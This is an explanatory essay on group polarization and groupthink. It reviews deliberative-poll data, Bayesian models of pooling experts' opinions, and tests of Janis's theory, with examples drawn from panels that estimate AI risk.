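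Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, with Fishkin as a co-author, analysed 21 of these polls from Britain, the United States, the European Union, China, Australia and Bulgaria. The polls included 5,736 people in 372 groups, or about 15 to a group. Counting each issue that each group discussed as one case gave 2,601 cases. The researchers placed every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral, and calculated

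*polarization = (group average after − group average before) × side*

where *side* is 1 if the group began above 0.5 and −1 if it began below. The result is positive when a group moves towards the nearer end of the scale and negative when it moves the other way.

Groups polarized in 45.4% of the cases, slightly less often than expected by chance. The average shift was −0.022, a small move towards the middle. In a group of 20, five people each moving a tenth of the scale would have a slightly larger effect. Members' opinions became more alike in 59.5% of the cases, but usually only a little. Participants did change their minds, moving by an average of 0.203, a fifth of the whole scale, but their moves mostly cancelled out.

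This is far more evidence than the ten Colorado groups provide, and it comes from longer and more serious discussions. However, the test is somewhat biased against finding polarization. People's answers vary randomly from day to day, so a group that starts just above 0.5 partly by chance will tend to fall back later, and the formula counts this as moderation. From Stoner's data, one would also expect groups near the middle to move least, yet the test gives them as much weight as groups with a strong lean.

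Luskin and colleagues credit the design of the polls for the lack of systematic polarization. Participants who need not reach a consensus have less reason to go along with an emerging majority, and the moderators discourage them from announcing which policy they prefer or taking a show of hands. Random assignment gives most groups a mix of opinions, and the briefing papers supply arguments that no member would have raised. The researchers concede that there is little systematic evidence on what each feature contributes, and all the polls share most of them. Sunstein had already noted in 1999 that Fishkin's groups did not systematically polarize, and he attributed this to the briefing materials.

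Most of these features would be easy to copy in an expert panel, and the Delphi method and the IDEA protocol already avoid a forced consensus. Random sampling would be harder, because the organiser of a panel on AI risk has to invite experts on the subject, many of whom may already know and agree with one another.

### Two objections to Sunstein

The philosopher David Estlund argues that the evidence for discussion is stronger than Sunstein makes it look. In Estlund (2009), *On Sunstein's Infotopia*, a response to a 2006 book that draws on much of the same research, he says that Sunstein switches between asking whether a group does better with discussion than without it and asking whether it does as well as its best member. The second standard is of little practical use when nobody knows who the best member is. On brainteasers, groups did better than their average member but worse than their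 best, which Sunstein counts among his reasons for doubt and Estlund counts as a success.

Sunstein and Estlund also disagree about Thorndike's experiment, in which groups answered 66% of questions correctly and individuals 62%. Sunstein stresses that the gain was small, while Estlund stresses that there was one. By Estlund's standard, though, the right comparison is with a vote taken without discussion. Thorndike's other figures allow a rough estimate of how such a vote would have done. Groups followed a correct majority 79% of the time and abandoned a wrong one 44% of the time. At those rates, groups would reach 66% overall if the majority started out right about 63% of the time, ignoring groups that began evenly split. This suggests that discussion beat a silent vote by about three percentage points, which supports Estlund, but only slightly.

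Estlund also suspects, by his own account as an outsider, that psychologists have an incentive to look for failures, because an experiment in which good reasons prevailed would be too obvious to publish. For example, he predicts that 20 people sharing one copy of a college entrance exam would beat the best of 20 people who took it alone. He is very likely right, but an exam is an intellective task and polarization research deals mostly with judgmental ones, so this part of his argument does little to challenge that research.

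The political theorist Hélène Landemore and the psychologist Hugo Mercier reply to the "law" more directly in *Talking It Out With Others vs. Deliberation Within* (2012). They start from the argumentative theory of reasoning, which Mercier developed with Dan Sperber. On this theory, the ability to reason evolved mainly to help people convince others and judge others' arguments, rather than to help them think alone.

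This would explain why people making a case look for support and overlook objections, a habit psychologists call confirmation bias. In a group with real disagreement, each side corrects the other, because people are much better at finding faults in arguments they disagree with. The theory predicts polarization in groups that agree, since everyone supplies supporting arguments and nobody has a reason to examine them.

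Landemore and Mercier conclude that polarization is no argument against deliberation, because like-minded people who never consider the other side are not really deliberating. This makes their claim partly true by definition, and a panel does not know in advance whether it will meet their standard. Sunstein replies that even like-minded people hold somewhat different views, exchange them and become more extreme anyway.

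The prediction behind the definition is easier to test and has held up fairly well. In Vinokur and Burnstein's experiment, members of evenly divided groups moved towards each other. In the pilot-hiring study by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, groups that disagreed did better than unanimous ones even when nobody started out right. Landemore and Mercier also argue against replacing discussion with private thought, because a person thinking alone has a limited pool of arguments too, and no colleague to add to it. Averaging individual judgements helps if people's pools differ, but if they all lean the same way, the average will too.

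### What a shift on a scale can show

None of the attitude studies can show whether a group's views got better or worse, because an attitude scale has no correct answer. The Boulder groups may have become more liberal because they heard good arguments or because they wanted to please their neighbours, and the measured shift would be the same. Formal models of reasoning are needed to determine whether evidence can justify the more extreme view.

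Extremity also depends on the scale researchers hand out, as Sunstein notes, and the wording of the question affects where people start. The same person may oppose "quotas" and favour "remedial steps for traditionally disadvantaged groups", and discussion could strengthen both opinions.

Whether a shift in opinion counts as polarization can depend on the scale used to measure it. The Delphi panel put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5%. If discussion had raised that to 30%, Luskin and colleagues' formula would give −0.085, a move towards the middle, because 30% is closer to 50%. If the same experts had instead rated their concern from 0 to 10 and moved from 7 to 8, the formula would record polarization, though both shifts could mean that they had become more worried. A study of whether such panels polarize would have to define in advance what counts as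 their initial lean, and 50% would be a poor choice of neutral point for a rare event.

Comparing several groups reveals more than following one. If two panels estimate the same probability from the same published evidence, and the lower estimate falls and the higher one rises after they talk separately, at least one panel must have moved away from the truth. An organiser can check for this before the outcome is known by splitting a large panel in two. The discussions may still be useful. In the Buenos Aires experiment on estimates such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, the groups also moved further apart, but the average across groups became more accurate.

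## Formal models: when a more extreme view is the right one

Unlike experiments on attitudes, a formal model can show whether a group that became more extreme also reasoned badly, because its author decides what evidence each member has and can calculate what the group should believe after sharing it. That belief is often more extreme than any member's was beforehand.

*Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) discusses an example from the philosopher David Christensen. A doctor works out the dose of a drug and is 97% confident in it. An equally qualified colleague works it out separately, reaches the same dose and is 96% confident. If they averaged their confidence levels, the first doctor would become less confident after learning that someone else had reached the same answer. Two separate calculations that agree are better evidence than one, so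 both doctors should end up above 97%. Easwaran and colleagues call this "synergy".

### Odds and the weight of evidence

Odds make it easy to calculate how far the doctors should move. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, 60% is 1.5 to 1, 80% is 4 to 1, and 10% is 1 to 9.

The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true, divided by how probable it would be if the claim were false. If 60% of dangerous AI systems fail a certain safety test and 40% of harmless ones do, a failed test has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability, then takes a simple form:

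*new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio*

Suppose five researchers each start at 50% that a system is dangerous. Each runs a different test, the system fails all five, and each researcher privately moves to 60%. If the test results are independent given whether the system is dangerous, the five likelihood ratios of 1.5 multiply. The pooled odds are then 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, which is a probability of 88%, while any average of the private estimates would be 60%.

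If all five had instead read the report of the same test, only one likelihood ratio would apply, and the right answer would still be 60%. If discussion took them to 88%, they would have counted one test five times.

For the doctors, the odds are about 32 to 1 and 24 to 1. Multiplying them gives a probability of 99.9%.

Easwaran and colleagues propose this multiplication as a shortcut. A perfect reasoner would need to know beforehand how likely a colleague was to report each possible number if the claim were true and if it were false. With two colleagues who give probabilities to the nearest tenth on two claims, the reasoner would have to track more than 300,000 possibilities.

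### Where everyone started

Multiplying the reported odds works only if people with no evidence would say 50%. Easwaran and colleagues imagine three friends in Southern California who want to know whether Saturday will be sunny. It is sunny there 80% of the time, so if all three say 80%, none of them has learned anything about Saturday. Multiplying their odds would give 64 to 1, or 98%. The correction is to count only how far each person has moved from the shared starting point:

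*pooled odds = starting odds × the product, over all members, of (member's odds ÷ starting odds)*

The starting point matters a lot for rare events. Suppose five experts each put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, each based on separate evidence.

| Where all five experts started | What each expert's evidence did to the odds | Pooled probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | multiplied them by 2.1 | 69% |
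| 10% | left them unchanged | 10% |
| 20% | multiplied them by 0.44 | 0.4% |
| 50% | multiplied them by 0.11 | 0.002% |

A panel organiser would see the same five numbers in every row. To choose between the rows, they would have to ask the experts what each of them believed before seeing the evidence, which panels rarely do. Sethi and Yildiz (2012) show in *Public Disagreement* that when people have different starting views and don't know one another's, some of their private information never comes out.

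### Evidence that overlaps

Experts on AI read many of the same papers, so their evidence partly overlaps. Easwaran and colleagues suggest raising each person's odds to a power to account for this. If five people's opinions contain only as much information as three independent ones, each person's exponent is 3/5. For the researchers with the safety tests, the pooled odds become 1.5³, a probability of 77%.

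When everyone reports the same number, the exponents reduce to one quantity, *k*, the number of independent opinions to which the group's opinions are equivalent. For five researchers who started at 50%, pooling gives odds of 1.5*ᵏ*, with *k* = 1 if they all saw the same evidence and *k* = 5 if none of it overlapped. Averaging amounts to assuming that *k* is 1. The Good Judgment Project was in effect estimating *k* when it made its averaged forecasts more extreme. Easwaran and colleagues say the general problem of correlated opinions remains open.

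Conversation can make the evidence behind people's estimates overlap. Suppose three people start at 50% on a claim, and separate evidence moves one to 80% and the other two to 60%. Together they should reach 90%. But if the two at 60% talk first, both move to 69%. If the third person then combines all three estimates by multiplying the odds, the result is 95%, because the first two people's evidence is counted twice. This is a reason to collect private estimates before anyone has talked.

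People who share all their evidence can still learn from one another's interpretations of it. Easwaran and colleagues describe meteorologists who study the same data, which support either a 60% or a 40% chance of rain. If two of them are each 75% sure that the data support 60%, they both forecast 55%. Because they interpreted the data independently, learning that they agree should make them 90% sure of the 60% interpretation and raise their forecast to 58%. However many meteorologists agree, the forecast should never exceed 60%.

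Estimates of AI catastrophe may be more like these forecasts than like the safety tests. If the experts' evidence is mainly about how risky the situation is, and they all agree that the risk lies between 5% and 20%, no amount of pooling should move their estimate outside that range. The 69% and 0.4% in the table are therefore extremes of the probabilities that five reports of 10% could justify.

### Why the question matters

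Economists have worked out on which kinds of question a well-informed group should become more extreme. Sobel (2006), in *Information Aggregation and Group Decisions*, models people who want the same thing, hold different information and share it perfectly. Suppose they are choosing how much to invest in a risky asset. Each has weak evidence that it will do well, so each recommends a small stake. Once they learn that the others have similar evidence, they have good reason to invest more than any of them had recommended.

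When people guess a quantity, such as the number of balls in an urn, and are as likely to guess too high as too low, the group's guess should stay between the lowest and highest individual guesses. The same often holds for frequencies. Suppose one person has seen 6 heads in 10 tosses of a coin and another has seen 9 in 10. If both began by thinking every possible bias equally likely, they would put the chance of heads at 58% and 83%. Together they have seen 15 heads in 20 tosses, so they should say 73%. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) explains that, for opinions about an objective chance, the rule that Easwaran and colleagues propose amounts to adding the other person's evidence to one's own.

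There are exceptions even for quantities. Three jurors may have evidence that a company did at least $10,000, $50,000 and $200,000 of damage, respectively. The highest minimum makes the others irrelevant, so the jury should follow its most extreme member. An award near the top of what the jurors had privately favoured therefore does not prove that they reasoned badly.

Sometimes the members' own views give no information about the right decision. In another of Sobel's examples, each person privately learns whether one number is +1 or −1, and the group has to estimate the product of all the numbers. Alone, each person's best estimate is 0. After sharing, they know the product exactly, and because it is either +1 or −1, it is always more extreme than anyone's initial estimate. The example resembles a hidden profile, except that each person's information is useless on its own rather than misleading.

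Sobel (2014), in *On the relationship between individual and group decisions*, proves that nearly any group decision is rational given some arrangement of information among the members. One meeting that ends in an extreme position therefore can't show that a group reasoned badly, but observing many meetings is more informative. When the members' evidence is independent and of the same kind each time, and higher readings always justify higher decisions, the choices of two rational groups are constrained. If each member of one group favours at least as high a decision as their counterpart in the other, the first group can't choose a lower decision than the second.

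Roux and Sobel (2015), in *Group Polarization in a Model of Information Aggregation*, give conditions under which the best decisions for groups vary more from case to case than individuals' decisions do. A weather forecaster with no data would predict the average chance of rain every day, while one with good data would often say 5% or 90%. A group that pools its evidence is like the forecaster with good data, so its decisions should vary more.

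### Treating repeated evidence as new

Sobel's groups share their information perfectly and know exactly how much of it overlaps. Glaeser and Sunstein (2007), in *Extremism and Social Learning*, ask what happens when people underestimate the overlap, and call such people "Credulous Bayesians". Glaeser and Sunstein don't think this credulity is foolish, because most of what people hear from friends, about things like restaurants or the weather, is honest and new, and constant suspicion would be exhausting.

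In their model, people estimate a quantity that is 0 on average, such as how far a policy's effect differs from the usual one. Each person gets one noisy reading of it. In their example, prior knowledge carries as much weight as four readings, so each person moves only a fifth of the way from 0 to their own reading. Three people with readings of 0, 1 and 2 privately estimate 0, 0.2 and 0.4. If the readings are independent, the group should move three-sevenths of the way from 0 to the average reading of 1. Its estimate is then 0.43, which is more extreme than any member's private estimate.

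Suppose that half of the error variance in each reading comes from a shared source, such as the same newspaper. The three readings are then worth only 1.5 independent ones. The right answer is 0.27, but a fully credulous group would still say 0.43.

The table below shows the average squared error over many such cases, calculated with their formulas, and includes the plain average of the private estimates for comparison.

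| Average squared error, group of three | No shared error | Half shared | All shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member alone | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Average of the private estimates | 0.173 | 0.187 | 0.200 |
| Discussion that allows for overlap | 0.143 | 0.182 | 0.200 |
| Discussion that ignores overlap | 0.143 | 0.204 | 0.265 |

When the readings are independent, discussion clearly beats averaging. When half the error is shared, even perfect reasoners gain almost nothing by talking, and credulous ones do worse than a single member would alone, though they mistakenly believe their error is only 0.143. The credulous group's error increases with group size, reaching 0.301 with ten members and half the error shared, while averaging gives 0.182.

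Glaeser and Sunstein show that a mixed membership helps groups of credulous people more than groups of perfect reasoners. If half the members rely on one source and half on another, the errors each half shares partly cancel out, even if nobody corrects for them.

It is less certain that people are this credulous. In an experiment that Glaeser and Sunstein cite, 19% of people asked alone agreed that society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened, while 58% agreed when they saw that four others did. Some of them may have gone along without believing it, though. Bougheas, Nieboer and Sefton (2015), in *Risk Taking and Information Aggregation in Groups*, found the reverse of credulity when people in a laboratory received reports of one another's private signals about a risk. Many gave less weight to reports that agreed with their own signal and more to reports that conflicted with it.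 A group of such people would end up less extreme than its evidence warranted.

### Simulated conversations

Some philosophers and psychologists simulate the discussion itself, message by message. Olsson's *A Bayesian Simulation Model of Group Deliberation and Polarization* (2013) uses a program called Laputa. Each simulated person has a degree of belief in a claim and a degree of trust in their sources, and revises both by Bayes' theorem. Groups that lean one way at the start become more extreme in that direction, as human groups do, and their members come to trust one another more.

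A simplified case shows how belief and trust can reinforce each other. A listener is 60% sure of a claim and thinks a speaker is equally likely to be a good source, right 80% of the time, or a useless one, right half the time. When the speaker asserts the claim, the listener's belief should rise to 74%. Trust, the probability that the speaker is a good source, should rise from 50% to 53%, because good sources are more likely than useless ones to say things that are probably true. If the speaker asserts the claim again and the listener counts this as fresh evidence, belief rises to 82% and trust to 62%. If the speaker was only repeating the point, the second assertion should have changed neither.

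Olsson writes in *Why Bayesian Agents Polarize* that Pallavicini, Hallsson and Kappel showed in 2018 that polarization in Laputa is very robust. This could mean that polarization is rational, because agents who follow Bayes' theorem polarize, but it could equally mean that the agents are missing something a rational person would notice. In *Rational Polarization*, Assaad and Hahn lean towards the second view of the earlier models, whose agents they consider too limited to show that polarization is rational. In the model they use instead, groups can still polarize when members share only their best evidence.

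Selective sharing can mislead a group even without repetition. Suppose each of the five researchers in the earlier example had two findings, one that doubles the odds of danger and one that cuts them by a quarter. Together these multiply the odds by 1.5, so each researcher is at 60% as before, and full sharing would again take them to 88%. If they all mention only the stronger finding, and everyone takes what they hear at face value, each researcher doubles their own odds of 1.5 four times, once for each colleague, and reaches odds of 24 to 1, or 96%.

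Listeners could correct for this if they knew exactly how selective their colleagues were. *Learning from Shared News* (Bowen, Dmitriev and Galperti, 2022) models people who update by Bayes' theorem and know that some of their friends share selectively. Their beliefs can still diverge if they misjudge even slightly how selectively those friends share and the information is poor enough.

Limited memory is another possible cause. In *Rational social and political polarization* (2019), simulated people can't remember every argument they hear, so they keep the ones that fit together, and their groups tend to split into opposing subgroups. Benoît and Dubra argue in *When do populations polarize?* (2019) that unbiased people who see the same evidence can move further apart. Both effects are divisions into camps rather than group polarization.

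Groups can polarize without any exchange of evidence. Turner and Smaldino, in *Stubborn extremism as a potential pathway to group polarization*, propose that groups shift because people with extreme views are harder to move. Suppose three people stand at 1, 1 and 4 on some scale, so their average is 2. If the two moderates move halfway to that average and the extremist stays put, the new positions are 1.5, 1.5 and 4, and the average rises to about 2.3 although nobody has offered a reason.

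### Judging the laboratory shifts

These models suggest that a shift to a more extreme view is justified to the extent that members brought independent evidence and discounted whatever they had in common. If they did, groups that shift should be more accurate over many cases. The outcome of one case proves little, since researchers who are justifiably 88% confident should still be wrong about one time in eight.

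The risky shift fits the independence condition poorly. Stoner's students all read the same short descriptions, so they could learn from each other only how others had interpreted them. In the meteorologists' case, learning this justified a move of three points. Sobel notes that people react differently to the same materials, which suggests that they interpret them differently, and treats these different interpretations as a stand-in for different information. This simplification is reasonable, but it makes it easy to explain any shift by assuming that the interpretations were independent. The students' answers can't be checked for accuracy, because they were judgments about how much risk to accept.

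Glaeser and Sunstein think the Colorado groups also moved further than they should have. The people of Boulder had heard much the same things about affirmative action and civil unions for years, and few participants had new information about climate change. This is a judgment, since they didn't measure what people knew. Someone in Boulder who had never discussed the climate treaty could have heard a good argument for it in those fifteen minutes. But if the discussions really contained so little that was new, a perfect reasoner would have moved much less.

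Sobel cites evidence from outside the laboratory that investment clubs make riskier investments than individuals, as his model would predict for groups with better information. But the clubs earned lower returns than individual investors, who did worse than the market. Clubs and individuals may differ in other ways, but the result doesn't suggest that the clubs took more risk because they knew more.

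Groups that had independent evidence often moved too little. Gigone and Hastie's groups only matched the average of their members' estimates, and Daniel Myers's students were less sure than their two clues justified when the clues agreed. Laboratory groups seem to become more extreme when members have little new to tell one another, and to stay near the average when they have a lot. The tasks were very different, so this contrast is only suggestive. If it holds for expert panels, they could be overconfident about what everyone has read and give too little weight to what only one member knows.

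A modeller can calculate the right answer only because they decide who knows what, and nobody has that information about a real group. Five experts who move from 10% to 30% after a meeting could have pooled separate evidence, counted the same report five times or followed a stubborn colleague. The same explanations are possible for a community of AI forecasters whose estimates all move in one direction. An organiser can narrow the possibilities by asking each expert, before the meeting, what their first estimate was and which sources changed it. If all five name the same report, they have little reason to move to a more extreme estimate after discussing it.

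## Case studies of groupthink and the attempts to test them

The simulated groups in formal models fail because members misjudge the evidence they hear. Members of real groups may also keep doubts to themselves, and Irving Janis, a psychologist at Yale, built a theory around that silence. His 1971 magazine article *Groupthink* starts from the question President John F. Kennedy asked after the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs: "How could we have been so stupid?" Janis ruled out stupidity, since Kennedy's advisers were among the ablest people in the US government, and blamed the way they behaved as a group.

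Irving Janis developed the idea of groupthink in a 1972 book and revised it in 1982. He defined groupthink as what happens when the members of a close-knit group want unanimity more than they want a realistic look at the alternatives. He chose the word to echo George Orwell's "doublethink" and admitted that "the invidiousness is intentional".

### From cohesion to fiasco

*Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) sets out groupthink theory as a causal chain before criticising it. In the theory, certain conditions make group members seek agreement, and the urge to agree produces symptoms. The symptoms damage the way the group decides, which makes success less likely.

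| Stage | What Janis included |
|---|---|
| Conditions | Cohesion, the one condition he thought necessary. Also insulation from outsiders, a leader who promotes a favourite option, no habit of methodical procedure, members with similar backgrounds and ideology, stress from an outside threat, and low self-esteem after failures or during a very hard task |
| Eight symptoms | An illusion of invulnerability, belief in the group's own morality, explaining away warnings, stereotyped views of opponents, self-censorship, an illusion of unanimity, pressure on dissenters, and "mindguards" who keep unwelcome information from the group |
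| Defects in deciding | Too few alternatives and aims considered, no second look at the preferred option or the rejected ones, a poor search for information, a biased reading of it, and no contingency plan |
| Outcome | A lower chance of success |

Most groups have some features of groupthink some of the time. Janis therefore wrote in 1989 that an investigator has to find "practically all the symptoms", not just a few, along with the conditions and the defects. Few people who have used the term since have applied that standard.

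### Two decisions about Cuba

Early in 1961 Kennedy took over a CIA plan to land about 1,400 Cuban exiles and bring down Fidel Castro. They landed on April 17, and within three days Castro's forces had killed or captured nearly all of them. The planners had assumed nobody would connect the invasion to the United States and the exiles' morale was high. But according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, the press had already covered the training, and the CIA had lied to the exiles and put down a mutiny among them. The planners also thought the exiles could escape to the Escambray Mountains if the landing failed, but the mountains were some 80 miles away.

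Several people doubted the plan. The historian Arthur Schlesinger, then a White House adviser, opposed it in memos to Kennedy but said little in the meetings. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, privately told Schlesinger to stop pushing because the president had made up his mind. Janis counts Robert Kennedy as a mindguard for this. Senator William Fulbright spoke against the plan at a meeting, but the president went on asking the others for their verdicts without opening Fulbright's objections to discussion.

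Many of the same people met again in October 1962, after the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. This time, in Janis's account, Kennedy stayed away from some of the meetings, split his advisers into subgroups, brought in outside experts and had two trusted aides attack every proposal. The group chose a naval blockade over an air strike, and the Soviet Union withdrew the missiles. Janis used the crisis, along with the Marshall Plan for rebuilding Europe after the Second World War, to show what a group looks like without groupthink.

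Comparing the two Cuban decisions rules out intelligence and personality as explanations for the difference between them, because the people were much the same. But the group was presumably at least as cohesive in 1962, and the threat was far greater, so Janis's main condition can't explain the difference either.

In 1989, Clark McCauley checked Janis's cases for eight conditions of groupthink, according to Esser's (1998) review, *Alive and Well after 25 Years*. McCauley treated the Cuban missile crisis as two decisions, because the advisers had agreed quickly on a military response and thought carefully only about which one to choose. He counted the quick agreement as groupthink. The careful choice of a blockade had five of the eight conditions, as many as the Bay of Pigs decision.

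All eight decisions McCauley examined involved a cohesive group and an external threat, so neither condition could separate the good decisions from the bad. Aldag and Fuller counted the other six conditions and found them in 21 of 36 possible instances (58%) in the six groupthink decisions and 5 of 12 (42%) in the other two. Without the cover-up of the Watergate burglary by President Nixon's aides, the 58% falls to 50%. The remaining gap could have vanished if McCauley had judged a single condition differently.

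Historians also disagree about whether the missile crisis was a model of good deliberation. Qureshi (2026), in *The Application of the Theory of Groupthink to the Cuban Missile Crisis*, argues that Kennedy's advisers worked from a false premise throughout. They believed the missiles were part of a Soviet plan against West Berlin, but in her view Moscow was responding to American missiles in Turkey and covert operations against Cuba. Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, favoured a peaceful settlement without a blockade, and the White House smeared him as an appeaser. If she is right, the group Janis considered healthy also punished a dissenter, and its success was partly due to luck.

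### Scoring the records

In 1979 the psychologist Philip Tetlock tried to test Janis's case studies quantitatively by analysing the leaders' public statements. In the groupthink cases, leaders described the issues more simply and spoke more favourably of their own side than in the others. They did not speak more harshly of their opponents, although the theory predicts that they would. Public statements are a poor guide to private meetings, however, because a president announcing a military escalation has reason to make it sound simple even if his advisers debated it carefully.

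In 1992, Tetlock and four colleagues used a method called a Q-sort to study ten decisions, Janis's original seven and three that he had suggested as candidates. In a Q-sort, a rater sorts a fixed set of statements about a group by how well each one describes it, which gives every case a profile in the same terms. The raters described each group as historians had portrayed it, and the researchers compared the profiles with ideal types, including a groupthink type and a "vigilant" one.

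The profiles matched Janis's classification of all seven cases. Neville Chamberlain's cabinet, which appeased Nazi Germany, also fitted the groupthink type. The groups behind the American missions to rescue the crew of the ship Mayaguez in 1975 and the hostages in Iran in 1980 did not. Both groups had been fairly vigilant, but their missions still failed or proved costly.

The researchers also estimated the strength of each link in the chain. They found strong links from faults in a group's structure and procedure to the search for agreement, from that search to the symptoms, and from the symptoms to poor decision making. The links from cohesion and from a stressful situation were weak. This is the best evidence from historical cases that part of the chain holds, but it rests on ten decisions, and the historians who supplied the descriptions all knew how those decisions had turned out.

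The profile for the Iran mission also contradicts an earlier study, in which Steve Smith found all eight symptoms in the same decision. Smith had searched the record for examples of each symptom, and a long enough record usually contains some.

Later evidence has made the original cases less clear. In 1998 Roderick Kramer returned to the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam with declassified documents, oral histories and memoirs that Janis never had. He concluded that the wish to keep the group together mattered less than Janis thought. Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson judged their options mostly by the political consequences, and wanted to avoid looking weak or losing politically at home. On this reading, the decisions were still bad, but mainly because of the presidents' political aims.

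Kramer's account can also explain Schlesinger's silence, since an adviser who knows that the president has decided has little to gain by objecting. McCauley had drawn a similar distinction within Janis's cases. He concluded that in the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions some members complied in public without being persuaded, while in the other groupthink decisions members came to share the group's beliefs. Janis had treated groupthink mostly as sincere belief.

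### Starting from the failures

Janis began with disasters and looked for what the groups behind them had in common. Suppose that in 80% of fiascos somebody kept quiet about a serious doubt. If the same was true of 80% of decisions that turned out well, silence would not help predict which decisions fail, and a researcher who studied only fiascos would not find this out.

Janis included only two successes, and he chose them himself. James Esser and Joanne Lindoerfer's study of the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger had no comparison group, as they acknowledged. They sorted 88 statements from the official report on the accident by whether they indicated the presence or absence of groupthink. Twice as many indicated its presence as its absence, and the ratio rose during the last day before the launch. Aldag and Fuller add that a rising ratio could simply show a group settling on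 a decision, as every group must.

Knowing the outcome also affects how people judge the process. Aldag and Fuller cite an experiment in which people who learned that a group had failed inferred that it had worked badly.

Gregory Herek, Janis and Paul Huth avoided part of this problem by scoring decision-making in 19 international crises that American presidents faced between 1947 and 1973, not just in disasters. Crises with more defects in the decision process tended to turn out worse for US interests and to increase international conflict. This supports the last step in Janis's theory, that poor procedure leads to poor results, but it does not show whether cohesion or a wish for agreement caused the poor procedure.

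In 2005 the psychologist Robert Baron defended the idea in a different way. He accepted that the conditions Janis listed do not predict groupthink well, but argued that the symptoms are real and more common than Janis thought. Self-censorship, pressure on dissenters and a false sense of consensus occur in many kinds of ordinary groups, including temporary ones with no crisis to face. *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* (Rose, 2011), a review of more than 60 articles, cites Baron for the finding that groupthink occurs in far more settings than Janis envisaged.

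This explains why investigators keep finding symptoms, but it also makes each finding less informative. Suppose 80% of fiascos and 60% of other decisions show self-censorship, and one major decision in ten ends in a fiasco. Finding self-censorship then multiplies the odds of a fiasco by 1.33, which raises its probability from 10% to about 13%.

### What happened in the laboratory

An experimenter can create the conditions for groupthink first and then see whether the groups fail. Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies of any kind in the theory's first 25 years, a small number for an idea that had entered the dictionary by 1975.

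Of the conditions that Janis thought led to groupthink, cohesion has the least support from experiments. In 1977 Matie Flowers had 40 groups of four discuss a crisis at a school, and it made no difference whether the members were friends or strangers. In 1985 Carrie Leana compared strangers with students who had worked together for 15 weeks, and the strangers held back more information, the reverse of what Janis predicted. According to Esser, a pooled analysis of nine experiments found no overall relationship between cohesion and the quality of decisions. It found signs that cohesion harmed decisions in large groups when it came from personal liking, but not when it came from commitment to the task.

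Experiments have given more support to the theory's claims about leadership. Flowers trained some leaders to push their own solution and others to invite suggestions, and groups with directive leaders proposed fewer solutions and used fewer of the available facts. Leana found that groups with directive leaders tended to accept the leader's solution even though members privately agreed with it less, which suggests compliance. Aldag and Fuller point out that such results are close to true by definition, because closing off discussion reduces it. Turner and Pratkanis note that the same experiments found no harm to the final decisions. The evidence that directive leaders narrow discussion is therefore stronger than the evidence that they lead groups to bad decisions.

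Some evidence also suggests that methodical procedures help prevent groupthink. In three of the four experiments that Esser reviewed, groups with poor procedures disagreed less or made worse decisions, at least under some conditions. The jurors who acquitted the carmaker John DeLorean of drug charges in 1984 met most of Janis's conditions for groupthink but worked methodically, and two researchers found no symptoms of it among them. The evidence on insulation comes mainly from historical cases. In the only experiment on it, insulated groups considered fewer alternatives and made poorer decisions but, contrary to the theory, also felt more vulnerable and consulted experts more often.

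Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues came closest to producing a groupthink failure on purpose in *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness* (1992). They asked 180 students, in groups of three, to advise on an assembly line slowed by an ageing worker called Joe. The obvious answer, removing Joe, scored 3 out of 7, and rotating the workers every hour scored 7. To create cohesion, the researchers gave some groups a shared name and had them list what they had in common. To create a threat, they told some groups that they were being filmed and that the tapes of badly run groups would be shown in training courses.

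| Average quality of solution (1 to 7) | Low threat | High threat |
|---|---|---|
| Low cohesion | 2.32 | 3.87 |
| High cohesion | 3.40 | 2.39 |

Cohesive groups under threat did badly, as Janis would have expected. But groups with neither cohesion nor threat did just as badly, and either condition alone seemed to help. The symptoms of groupthink were not concentrated in the cohesive groups under threat. Members of cohesive groups said they felt more comfortable raising objections, and members of threatened groups said dissent annoyed them less.

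In a further experiment, all the groups were cohesive. Groups under no threat averaged 3.66, and groups under threat averaged 2.17. A third set faced the same threat while music played, and the experimenters told them the music would probably harm their performance. These groups averaged 3.68. The music had not affected performance in an earlier test, so it seems to have helped by giving the groups an excuse. Turner and colleagues concluded that groupthink is an effort to protect the group's good image, and that members no longer need to protect it when they can blame a failure on something else.

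Each condition had only about 15 groups of students who had just met, so the result needs replication beyond the one repeat by the same team. Still, it may explain why friendship alone had no effect in other studies, since the harm in this one came from combining a shared identity with a threat to it.

Won-Woo Park's experiment in 2000 tested more of the theory than any other. He gave 64 teams of four students a 50-minute role-playing task and tested 23 predictions. Aldag (2022) reports in *Groupthink*, an article in the British Psychological Society's magazine, that two predictions held and seven relationships were statistically significant in the opposite direction. If none of the predicted relationships existed, about one of the 23 tests would be significant by chance. Park's nine significant results suggest that there were real effects, but mostly not the ones Janis described. Park nevertheless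 called the predictions "only partially correct".

Students playing a role have little to lose, so the theory's defenders can say that the laboratory never produces the stress Janis had in mind. Choi and Kim (1999), in *The Organizational Application of Groupthink and Its Limitations in Organizations*, asked 108 employees in 30 company teams about a real crisis each team had been through in the past year. The six symptoms they measured fell into two clusters. Self-censorship, rationalizing and pressure on dissenters correlated with poor decision making (0.44), as Janis said, but hardly with worse results. The second cluster, feelings of invulnerability, morality and unanimity, correlated with better reported results (0.47).

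The causation behind that second correlation may be reversed, because a team that has just survived a crisis will probably remember itself as confident and united. Choi and Kim's measure of this cluster was also unreliable, and they called the result tentative. Like the experiments, however, it suggests that the eight symptoms are not a single syndrome. It may be harmful to suppress disagreement but not to believe in one's team.

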